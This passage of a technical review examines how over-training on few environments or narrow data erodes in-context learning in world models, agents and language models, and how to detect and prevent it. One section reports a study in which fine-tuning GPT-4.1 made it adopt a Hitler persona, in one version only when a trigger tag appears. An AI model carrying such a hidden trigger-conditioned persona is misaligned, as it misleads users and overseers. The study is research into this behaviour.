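Lin and colleagues also do not report how scores on the unseen games changed during training. The comparison in their table uses the final checkpoint, while the comparison of model sizes uses whichever checkpoint in the first 100 steps did best on the third attempt. Choosing that checkpoint requires scoring several, and publishing scores for the whole series would show whether the ability was still growing when training stopped. They left out the training games because success there rises quickly and is hard to tell apart from memorisation. That is sensible for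 testing generalisation, but a test for over-training needs the curves for both the training games and the unseen games.

### The missing checkpoints

Other agent studies have similar gaps. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the number of training tasks and repeats each setting 20 times, but it reports only final performance. *Vintix* (2025) describes an agent trained on 87 tasks, mostly in robotics and control, that could not yet handle significantly new ones. On one unseen task, opening a door, it held steady at 31% of the demonstrator's performance. On some others it improved through trial and error. Without earlier checkpoints, we can't tell whether the agent adapted better earlier in training. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) studies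 agents trained in a single environment, but its goal is good performance in a new one without any adaptation.

In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, overall performance with only three training settings peaked early and then declined, which closely parallels the result with the four cart-poles. But a fall in overall performance can come from worse first actions, less improvement afterwards, or both.

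None of these studies trained an agent by reward and measured, at a series of checkpoints, how it improved over repeated attempts in both seen and unseen environments. The 10,000-environment run in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* comes closest, because its model learned well from unseen environments before it began to decline. But that model was trained by imitation on recorded sequences, rather than by reward on its own attempts. An agent trained by reward could lose in-context learning sooner, because once it stops exploring, its experience no longer contains the information that makes learning from context useful. It could also lose this ability later, because agents trained on few levels sometimes fail to find the solutions they would need to memorise.

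## Language models trained further on narrow data

Large language models learn from text written by millions of people, which is far more varied than any set of regression vectors or mazes. If variety protects in-context learning, pretraining on such text should do it little harm. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further to follow instructions or do a particular job, is riskier because its data are narrower and developers often train on them several times.

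Experiments on language models use words, facts, labels or a persona, because text has no close equivalent of an environment like cart-pole. Many of them put an answer in the context that contradicts one in the weights. This tests whether a model relies on the context or the weights, but it doesn't directly measure how well the model would learn the rules of something new.

### Public checkpoints show no steady decline

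*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap grew abruptly after a few billion training tokens, then stayed constant for the rest of training. But a model can predict later tokens better either by learning something new from the text or by recognising a familiar kind of document, so a constant gap could hide a shift from one to the other.

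*ICLEval* (2024) tracked separate abilities during the pretraining of three models with one to seven billion parameters. Exact copying appeared very early. The ability to learn a rule from examples was still improving, very slowly, after about 200 billion tokens.

In newer tests, some models even get better at using the context as training continues. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts that define made-up word endings, such as "-or" for "big" and "-nak" for "many". Each prompt shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the fourth. A model can apply the definitions or wrongly copy the ending of the most similar example. Early in the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, the similar example influenced the answer more than the question itself did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, and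 accuracy passed chance at about 1.5 trillion.

Yang and colleagues also examined 16 other series of checkpoints, and only four ended clearly above chance. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that copying came first in two OLMo-2 models, and that the smaller one never learned to retrieve a label by the class of the item. However, both ways of answering in the word-ending test use the context. Every prompt has new endings, so the model has no memorized answer to use instead, and the test can't show whether memory displaces learning from context.

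In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from context or rely on memory. In one test, the prompt contains dozens of reviews with reversed labels, so praise is labeled "negative". A model that learns from the prompt keeps using the reversed labels, while one that relies on memory uses the usual ones. Checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models, switched back and forth between these behaviors throughout pretraining.

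The switches could be large and sudden. In another test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Comparing only the first two checkpoints would suggest that long training had destroyed the ability.

A single further training step barely changed the results, so the switches aren't step-to-step noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that different circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determine which ones dominate. In a small trial, they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour one behaviour, and the model settled into that behaviour. They also found a checkpoint from the middle of the run that generalised better after fine-tuning than the final one. A late checkpoint can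 therefore be worse than an earlier one even without a steady shift towards memory.

### Words that the model has never seen

Language models do steadily lose one narrow ability during pretraining. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced some embeddings with random numbers, so that only the surrounding text gave any information about those tokens. They call the ability to succeed under these conditions structural in-context learning. They call the ordinary form, in which all the embeddings stay as the model learned them, conditional in-context learning.

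People can do something similar. In "the gluck is wug", the word order suggests that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. To see whether a model makes this inference, Anand and colleagues used checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, public retrainings of a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a word's part of speech from the model's internal state, and applied it to three kinds of sentence:

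| Sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The dog is happy | How much the context adds to what the embeddings already contain |
| The happy is dog | Whether position or word identity decides the part of speech |
| The same pattern with two random embeddings | Whether position alone is enough |

As training went on, context contributed less to the embeddings, and its contribution shrank faster for common words than for rare ones. In the swapped sentences, the model came to treat "happy" as an adjective because of the word itself, despite its position. With random embeddings, accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance.

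The swapped sentences are weak evidence of harm, because calling "happy" an adjective in "The happy is dog" is hardly a mistake. Performance on random embeddings does fall, but the model may not have lost the ability to use word order. Training gradually sorts the embeddings of real words into groups, so a random embedding becomes less like them than it was at the start. In a small model that Anand and colleagues trained on artificial sentences, structural in-context learning disappeared just as the embeddings began to encode parts of speech.

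A test on Pythia-1.4B, a next-token prediction model, separates the two abilities more clearly. The model had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", with letters of the alphabet in place of X, Y and Z. Its accuracy rose to near-perfect over training. When the experimenters replaced X with a random embedding, accuracy rose and then fell below chance, which shows that the model became worse at using context with unfamiliar tokens while it improved with familiar ones.

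### Resetting the embeddings

If stored knowledge about words causes the loss, erasing it during training should prevent it. Anand and colleagues tried three ways to do this:

| Method | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active forgetting | Reset all embeddings every 1,000 steps or so | Handles unseen tokens, but keeps no knowledge in the embeddings |
| Temporary forgetting | Reset them early in training, then train normally | Uses memory for common tokens and context for rare or unseen ones |
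| Probabilistic temporary forgetting | While fine-tuning a finished model, replace about 10% of tokens with random embeddings, and restore the originals after each step | Handles unseen tokens and keeps the original embeddings |

They tested the first two methods on small models and artificial data. The length of the early phase controlled how much the model later relied on memory, and when that phase was too short, the model kept structural in-context learning only some of the time. Weight decay had protected copying in the image-label experiments, but it didn't protect structural in-context learning here.

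The third method worked on GPT-2 large, an older language model. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly completed only 2% of the syllogisms with an unseen token, where guessing between Y and Z would give 50%. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with random embeddings mixed in, it correctly completed 92.7%. Its accuracy with familiar letters fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with unseen tokens far below chance.

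The fine-tuning text was not a set of syllogisms, so the model probably could already complete them and failed only because of the strange embedding. In the image-label experiments, restoring an earlier first layer similarly brought back copying from the context. The method has not yet been shown to work in large-scale pretraining.

### A gate between memory and context

The MultiBERTs relied on memory sooner for common words than for rare ones. The gate model of Bryan Chan and colleagues, introduced earlier, offers a reason, because it chooses between a memory-based and a context-based predictor. The argument has four steps:

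1. **Memory improves with repetition.** Suppose an item always has the same label, out of C possible ones. After the model has seen the item N times, the average loss of a good memory-based predictor is at most about (C − 1) × ln N / 2N. With ten labels, that is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000.
2. **Context can have an error that repetition doesn't remove.** If some labels in the context belong to other items, the context-based predictor gives them some weight, because it can separate similar items from different ones only up to a limit.
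3. **The gate picks the better predictor for each input.** It starts with the context for an item the model has rarely seen and changes to memory once memory has the lower error.
4. **Training can find this gate.** The choice depends on errors on new data, which a model can't see in advance. But in a single pass through the data, every example is new when it arrives, so the two losses on it serve as a test. Chan and colleagues prove that standard gradient methods can use these losses to approach the choice that would have been best in hindsight.

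Suppose there are ten labels and the context-based predictor has a loss of 0.1. Memory overtakes it after about 250 examples of an item. That takes 25,000 sequences if the item appears in one of every 100, and 250 million if it appears in one of every million. During pretraining, a model could therefore rely on memory for common facts and still use the context for the many rare ones. Fine-tuning that repeats a few examples would quickly reach the point where memory overtakes context for those examples.

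Chan and colleagues tested the theory with two-layer transformers on artificial data. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones. It didn't fade at all when noise made the inputs hard to memorise.

Other results fit the theory less well. With very noisy images of handwritten characters, a model trained to use memory never did better than one trained to use context, yet the full transformer still lost its in-context learning. When every context contained the right label and both methods could solve the task, in-context learning lasted for millions of steps on artificial data but weakened on the characters. The theory doesn't settle this case. Also, unlike environment recognition, the theory's memory-based predictor ignores the context entirely.

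### Eight facts in a real language model

Chan and colleagues then tested whether memorised answers could override the context in Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where someone lives, such as "Where does Kaitlyn live?", whose answer was "Kingston". Half the names and cities were real and half were invented. Afterwards, the model answered six of the eight questions correctly from memory.

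The experimenters then added a sentence that placed each person in the invented city of Kjheergg. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, but the fine-tuned model did so only four times. Twice it gave the memorised city, including Kingston for Kaitlyn. The other two answers were "Kxxh" and "Kjee", which look more like failed attempts to copy the name than like memories.

Memory clearly replaced the context in two answers out of eight. When the experimenters used Toronto instead of Kjheergg, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed the context. They compared the model only before and after fine-tuning, and the test repeated the exact questions from the fine-tuning. The results show that memorising a fact can override a contradictory statement in the context, but not that it harms learning about other people or other kinds of question.

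### Reliance on context rises and falls during instruction tuning

In a larger experiment, *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that models' reliance on context rose and then fell during instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses. The study tracked three open models on three common datasets, testing them with questions about passages that contradict well-known facts. The share of cases in which Llama2-7B followed the passage rose from about 30% to 60%, then dropped to around 35%. Its average score on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the drop began.

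The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so repeated examples can't explain the decline. Newly memorised facts that contradict the test passages can't explain it either, because the decline also affected facts outside the tuning data. It persisted even when Goyal and colleagues kept only training examples that came with a relevant context.

Goyal and colleagues trace the shift from context to memory to a difference among the training examples. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the passage to answer which instrument she played. If it says the same about Einstein, the model may be able to answer from memory. Early in training, the first kind of example produces larger errors, and correcting them teaches the model to use the context. Once those errors are small, the second kind has more influence, and the model can reduce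 the remaining loss by answering from memory. They derived this sequence mathematically for a simplified one-layer transformer.

The image-label experiments had the same ambiguity, since context and memory gave the same answer throughout training. The cart-pole case differs because the model stored its four environments during the training that did the harm, while the language models relied on knowledge from pretraining.

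The composition of the tuning data matters for other kinds of context use too. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that tuned models became worse at using information the user supplies. The paper's 2024 version reports that instructions that depend on earlier context were rare in all three datasets examined. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that models trained with supporting text relied more on such text and less on stored knowledge.

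### Examples in the prompt are not enough

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that a model can fail to retain in-context learning even when every fine-tuning prompt includes worked examples for it to practise on. They fine-tuned four open models with one to eight billion parameters, mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian or Tamil. Each training prompt contained up to five example translations.

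The test of in-context learning put a paraphrase of the test sentence and its correct translation among otherwise random examples. The score rises when the output resembles the translations of the most similar examples. In models fine-tuned on prompts with random examples, this score fell steadily during fine-tuning. Afterward, closely related examples hardly improved these models' translations. Given such examples, they translated worse than models fine-tuned without any examples.

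Random examples rarely help with the current sentence, so training does little to reinforce their use. In the gate model, this corresponds to a context of mostly irrelevant labels, and predicting from memory soon has a lower error than predicting from context.

Choosing the most similar examples for every training prompt preserved in-context learning, but the models learned less of the task in their weights and translated worse when the prompt contained nothing similar. They also copied more from the examples regardless of whether these matched, at least in a stress test that paired sentences with the wrong translations.

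Malu and colleagues preserved both abilities by using a mixture of prompts. Most had random examples, some had similar ones, and others had a single similar example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the target sentence to some prompts. The results held when they varied the proportions between 10% and 50%, and the mixture also did well on database queries and on turning requests into a formal language.

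Each model in this study learned a single kind of task with short inputs, so the tests don't involve unseen environments. They show that a model can stop using examples for a task it has learned, but not whether it would also become worse at learning an entirely new task from examples.

### Counter-evidence against a fine-tuned persona

*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes a case in which context had less effect after more fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 90 harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as first-person answers. The model began to identify as Hitler, and its answers to unrelated questions became less acceptable. The researchers then filled the context with answers an ordinary AI assistant would give, such as that it has no physical form and doesn't wear glasses.

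This counter-evidence recovered 68% of the lost score on the unrelated questions after two passes through the facts, but only 14% after five.

This is a very small experiment. It covers one model and one persona, with five questions answered 20 times each, and another language model graded the answers. Because the 100 answers come from only five questions, they are not 100 independent tests, and a different set of questions could change the percentages considerably.

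Even if the numbers are right, the model may not have become worse at learning from context. It identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five. Treated as prior odds, those are about 2.4 to 1 and 99 to 1. Evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of 7.4 would lower 71% to 25%, but 99% only to 93%. The same sensitivity to evidence can therefore produce a large drop after two passes and a small one after five. Berczi and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which fine-tuning changes the model's starting assumptions.

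In another experiment that supports this, they trained a version that adopts the persona only when a question carries a special tag. Tagged counter-evidence reduced how often it identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, while untagged counter-evidence raised it to 72%. That model still responded strongly to context, but it treated the tag as part of the evidence.

### Catastrophic overtraining is a different effect

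Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where longer pretraining makes a model perform worse after it is modified. They gave checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the same kind of instruction tuning. The checkpoint pretrained on three trillion tokens had been better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after tuning it was about 2% worse on several benchmarks.

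That order of events distinguishes catastrophic overtraining from over-training on few environments, where the late cart-pole checkpoint was already worse on unseen cart-poles without any further change to its weights. Catastrophic overtraining is also unrelated to the number of environments, and the evidence for it comes from general benchmarks and prediction error, not from tests of learning in context. It fits the first meaning of "over-training", since OLMo-1B had passed 2,000 tokens per parameter when the problem appeared. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to three trillion tokens.

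The proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights. When small models had the same amount of random noise added to their weights, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and at some point the extra damage outweighs the gains from additional pretraining.

The real cause may be the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining, rather than the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) present evidence for this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. SmolLM3-3B trained at a constant rate for most of its run, and its sensitivity to noise stayed flat over that period. When the rate began to fall, both its sensitivity and the amount it forgot during fine-tuning rose sharply. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is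 a correlation, but the timing is hard to explain by token count alone.

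## Detecting the shift and preventing it

Training loss and loss on an ordinary validation set both keep improving while a model comes to rely on memorized environments, so neither can be used to detect the change. A useful test compares many checkpoints from one run on environments that the model never trains on. The simplest remedy is to use a checkpoint from before performance on those environments starts to decline. Other remedies change the data or the training, but much of the evidence for them comes from tasks quite unlike cart-poles and mazes.

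### Plotting error against context length

The measurement has four steps:

1. Assign whole environments, not individual trajectories, to either the training set or the held-out set.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training, and save them more often near the start, because widely spaced ones could miss an early low point like the one with 128 Markov chains.
3. Test every checkpoint on new trajectories from both seen and unseen environments, using the same recording method for both.
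4. Measure the error after a short context, a long one and several lengths in between. Stay within the length of the training sequences, because models can fail on longer contexts for reasons unrelated to memorising.

Plotting error against context length for each checkpoint then gives two curves, one for seen and one for unseen environments:

| What the model does | Seen environments | Unseen environments |
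|---|---|---|
| Learns the environment | Error falls with context | Error falls too, and ends close to the seen curve |
| Recognises a stored environment | Error falls quickly to a low level | Error levels off well above the seen curve, or rises |
| Neither | Flat | Flat, at the same level or higher |

Wang and colleagues' maze results include all three patterns. The L2World model trained on 32,000 mazes shows learning, and Dreamer, trained on 128, shows recognition. The Navigation World Model shows the third pattern. It predicts each frame from only the previous four, so it can't learn a maze from a long context.

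That model's score still varied in seen mazes, rising from 19.19 dB after 100 frames to 22.32 dB after 1,000, then falling to 21.06 dB after 10,000. A longer context can't explain these changes, so they probably come from chance or differences between the frames tested at each point. A rise of a decibel or two at a single point is therefore weak evidence of learning.

Real models often fall between the patterns. If the true rules of the training environments are available, comparing the model's error with the best-matching error, as in the cart-pole experiment, helps to tell the patterns apart.

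An easy test can also miss a decline that a harder one detects. In 2023, Singh and colleagues saw no decline on the standard in-context test in a short training run with 12,800 characters, but accuracy was already falling on a test with swapped labels, where the context contradicts what the model has stored.

To find which Markov chains a model had memorised from its training set, Gibson and colleagues scored each training chain by how closely the model's predictions matched those of the memorising predictor. Tests on held-out environments don't provide this information. The share of chains that counted as memorised followed an S-shaped curve during training. As a control, they scored 10,000 random chains using models that had no fixed set to memorise because they were trained on an unlimited supply of chains. This method requires exact knowledge of the training environments, so it suits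 simulators better than recordings of real machines.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an engineer trains a world model on four cart-poles and saves five checkpoints. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Training steps | Training loss | Seen error, 100 steps of context | Unseen error, 5 steps of context | Unseen error, 100 steps of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
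| 20,000 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 40,000 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.52 | **0.31** |
| 80,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 160,000 | **0.18** | **0.11** | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Training loss and error on seen cart-poles both favour the last checkpoint. Error on unseen cart-poles favours the one at 40,000 steps.

In the two columns for unseen cart-poles, the extra context lowers the error by 0.21 at 40,000 steps but by only 0.07 at 160,000 steps. The late model makes worse predictions from the start and improves less as it sees more of the new cart-pole.

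Mesbah and Wu summarise the difference between seen and unseen environments in a single number for each test environment:

G = log₁₀(error in that environment / average error in the training environments)

A value of 0 means equal errors, and 0.3 means the unseen error is about twice the seen error. In the example, G, computed from the average unseen error, is 0.19 at 40,000 steps and 0.71 at 160,000. But G would have risen to 0.45 even if the unseen error had stayed at 0.31, because the seen error fell. A growing gap therefore does not prove harm, and the choice of checkpoint should depend on the unseen error itself.

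An earlier checkpoint isn't always better. In Ku and colleagues' sine-wave experiments, models relied on memory first and on context later, so stopping early without measuring this would have kept a model that still relied on memory.

### More trajectories can't replace more environments

Errors differ from one cart-pole to another, so the average over a few of them is uncertain. If s is the standard deviation of the error between environments and n is the number of held-out environments, the standard error of the average is

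s / √n.

With a spread of 0.2 across environments, the standard error of the mean error is 0.2/√4 = 0.1 for four environments and 0.2/√64 = 0.025 for 64. Recording another thousand trajectories from the same four cart-poles makes the error estimate for each one more precise, but provides no information about a fifth.

In the invented example, the checkpoints at 20,000 and 40,000 steps differ by 0.07 in average error on unseen cart-poles. With four held-out cart-poles, that difference is smaller than the standard error of either average. A cart-pole that is hard to predict usually raises both checkpoints' errors, so it is better to calculate the difference between the checkpoints on each cart-pole and average those differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, their average over four cart-poles has a standard error of 0.025.

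The held-out environments should also resemble the ones the model will face later. Wang and colleagues reported results for their two ranges of physics separately. A single average could have hidden a failure in the wider range.

### Why the final score needs a third set

An engineer who chooses the checkpoint with the lowest error on the held-out cart-poles can't use that error as a fair estimate of future performance, because the checkpoint may have scored best partly by chance. The final score should come from a third set of environments that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint.

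If 20 checkpoints were equally good and had independent random errors, the best one would look better than it is by about 1.9 standard errors on average. For the same spread of 0.2, this bias is 0.19 with four environments and 0.05 with 64. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller in practice.

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, measured this effect with agents that land a simulated spacecraft. For an agent trained inside a world model, the best of 20 checkpoints scored 217.5 on the episodes used to choose it and 189.5 on new ones. The score of an agent trained without a world model fell from 193.0 to 183.7. The first agent seemed clearly better on the selection episodes, but the difference on new episodes was within the noise. The new episodes came from the same environment, so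 the result shows the need for a third set but not how large the bias is across environments.

In some runs in their study, a world model's prediction error on recorded data kept falling while the success of planning with the model peaked and then collapsed. None of 108 summaries of offline measurements reliably predicted the collapse, so developers have to check for it by using the model to choose actions.

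The second warning is against relying on a single run. With the same data, settings and random seed, a run collapsed on one type of graphics processor but not on another. These collapses happened in a single environment and are a different problem from the loss of in-context learning, but they show why a turning point found in one run may not apply to the next.

### What early stopping costs

In the invented example, using the checkpoint at 40,000 steps instead of the last one lowers the error on unseen cart-poles from 0.57 to 0.31 and raises it on seen ones from 0.11 to 0.20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model will meet new cart-poles. If p is the share of sequences that come from new ones, the earlier checkpoint has the lower average error when

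0.26p > 0.09(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 26%. A factory that will only ever run the same four machines should use the last checkpoint. So should a user for whom errors on familiar machines are much more costly than errors on new ones.

A developer with enough compute to run both checkpoints could compare their errors on the context so far, then use whichever has predicted the current cart-pole better. Either way, it makes sense to save early checkpoints, because Singh and colleagues found that once a model fully relies on stored labels, further training may not produce the ability to learn from context.

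Turnbull and Simon argue that even the best stopping point typically falls short of the general solution. The earlier example with slopes of −1 and +1 was an exception, because their mean and variance happened to match the broad distribution. Suppose the training slopes are 0.5 and 1.5, the true slope is −1, and the context again has three noise-free points at x = 1 with a noise variance of 0.25. The memorising predictor estimates 0.5. A learner that has so far fitted only a straight line estimates −0.5, because it has learned that the training slopes average 1 and vary little. Ridge regression gives −0.92. Stopping early reduces the error from 1.5 to 0.5, but getting close to ridge's 0.08 would require better training slopes.

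### How much weight decay is enough

In their 2023 experiments with handwritten characters, Singh and colleagues tried to keep in-context learning without stopping training early by adding an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss. They used two random starts per setting.

As the multiple increased, in-context learning declined more slowly, and at moderate values it lasted for the whole run. At those values, in-weights learning rose slightly at first and then faded. Above 0.0001, the penalty was too strong for the model to keep either ability. In-context learning declined again, and accuracy on the in-weights test never rose above zero.

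Singh and colleagues conclude that copying from the context needs smaller weights than storing labels. This is plausible because a single copying procedure works for all 1,600 characters, while memorizing requires storing a label for each one. But the penalty that preserved copying left the model with little or no in-weights learning. The only effective way they found to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

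The right penalty strength will differ between tasks. A stronger penalty can make predictions worse overall, as it did in regression, so choosing the strength requires the same held-out environments as early stopping. If the training loss includes a penalty, that term has to be removed before comparing training and test error, as *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* does for its learning curves.

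Suppressing memory can harm performance on new inputs. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), networks had to add the labels of three images. Ten of the images appeared only once in training, and the test used them in new combinations. Without weight decay, the network memorised the rare images and had a test loss of 0.18. Weight decay strong enough to prevent memorisation raised the test loss to 2.87, although the training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.02. The test inputs combined familiar parts, so such memories would help less on a cart-pole with entirely new physics.

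### Deleting old data

A developer with a fixed set of environments can still change how the model uses the recordings. In *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) improved some agents by deleting recordings.

The agents have two parts. An estimator infers the physics from the last four states and actions, and a policy chooses actions suited to that physics. The estimator trains in six rounds, each of which adds trajectories from the agent using the latest estimator. Early trajectories come from a worse agent and are less like the data the estimator will receive in use, so the method deletes a random share of all stored trajectories after each round. If it deletes 20% each time, a trajectory has a 41% chance of surviving four deletions, so old trajectories become rarer but some remain.

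The experimenters trained on 300 environments per task and measured the worst shortfall in reward compared with an agent that knows the true physics. A shortfall of 0.5 means that, in its worst environment, the agent's reward is 50% lower. These are averages over six control tasks:

| Estimator | No deletion | Best deletion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
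| GRU (recurrent) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Large feedforward network | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Deletion helped the three small networks and harmed the large one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards deletion, because the experimenters tried three deletion rates and kept the best for each task and network. However, even with the rate fixed at 50%, deletion improved the LSTM's results on five of the six tasks. On two of the tasks, the small feedforward network did better with alternatives to random deletion, which were deleting only the oldest trajectories, or keeping everything and training on a random sample.

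This is weak evidence for a remedy against over-training on few environments. The method removes outdated trajectories, not environments, so a model trained on four cart-poles would still have only four after half of the recordings were deleted. The study also didn't test whether long training made the estimator worse on new physics.

### Simulating neighbours and averaging agents

Chapman and colleagues use recordings from one environment to approximate others nearby. Suppose a recording shows how a pendulum moved after a push. If the equations show how quickly the next state changes with gravity, then

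new next state ≈ recorded next state + (rate of change with gravity) × (change in gravity).

The method adjusts the reward in a similar way. Doubling the change in gravity roughly quadruples the error in the estimated value of an action, so the approximation works only for environments close to the original.

In tests with a pendulum and simulated running animals, agents trained with this method usually did better than agents trained on the original recordings alone, and often came close to agents trained on real data from nearby environments. The method requires smooth dynamics with known derivatives. The experimenters also told the agents the physics of each environment, so the agents did not need to infer it from context. Training a model to infer the physics would require applying the same change in gravity to every transition in a sequence, because otherwise the context would mix several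 environments.

Another approach starts from a finished agent. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained several new networks to imitate one agent and averaged their actions. One task was to move a robot arm to a target, with the arm's base in one of a few training positions. The table shows the reward in new positions, where about 1.17 is the reward in the training positions:

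| Training positions | Networks averaged | Reward in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Averaging 100 networks helped less than adding four training positions. More varied recordings from the same positions also helped. In a harder version of the task, adding recordings with random starting poses raised the reward in new positions from 0.39 to 0.49. These agents don't learn from context, so the gains come from a better fixed policy.

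Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from one run would take less compute than training 100 networks, but it might not work here. In the regression experiments, averaging worked badly for models that had probably learned different solutions. An early and a late checkpoint of an over-trained model may also have learned different solutions, although they may be more compatible because they come from the same run.

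### Comparing the remedies by what they need

Training on more environments is the prevention method with the most evidence, which comes from regression, Markov chains, cart-poles, mazes and agents. It sometimes reduces accuracy on each training environment. Gu and colleagues raised the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total amount of data fixed. With a fixed transformation of the inputs, their model improved on unseen tasks but got worse on the training tasks. With a learned transformation, the main effect was an improvement on unseen tasks.

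Longer contexts give a model more evidence about a new environment, but they helped most when the model had trained on many environments. In unseen mazes, training on long walks instead of short ones added 4.3 dB for the model trained on 32,000 mazes and 1.9 dB for the model trained on 128.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| More environments | New sources of data | Models may need more context to adapt |
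| A wider spread | Control over which environments to include | Extreme environments may be hard to build or record |
| Longer contexts | Long recordings and enough memory | Helps less with few environments |
| Weight decay | A new training run for each strength | Can suppress useful memory |
| Random deletion | Data collected over several rounds | Harmed the larger network |
| Simulated neighbours | Known, smooth dynamics | Covers only similar environments |
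| Averaged imitators | A trained agent and several extra networks | Tested only on agents that don't adapt |
| Early stopping | Saved checkpoints and held-out environments | Lower accuracy on seen environments |

Two other methods from earlier experiments also change the training, one by choosing regression vectors whose statistics match the broad distribution and the other by resetting a language model's embeddings. Both worked in their own settings, but it isn't clear what their equivalents would be for a cart-pole.

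Early stopping requires held-out environments, which a developer could instead use for training, as in the first remedy. A developer with 68 cart-poles will probably get a better model by training on 48 and dividing the other 20 between checkpoint selection and the final score than by training on four and testing on 64. If the training run is finished and can't be repeated, a few new cart-poles are still enough to check whether an earlier checkpoint is better.
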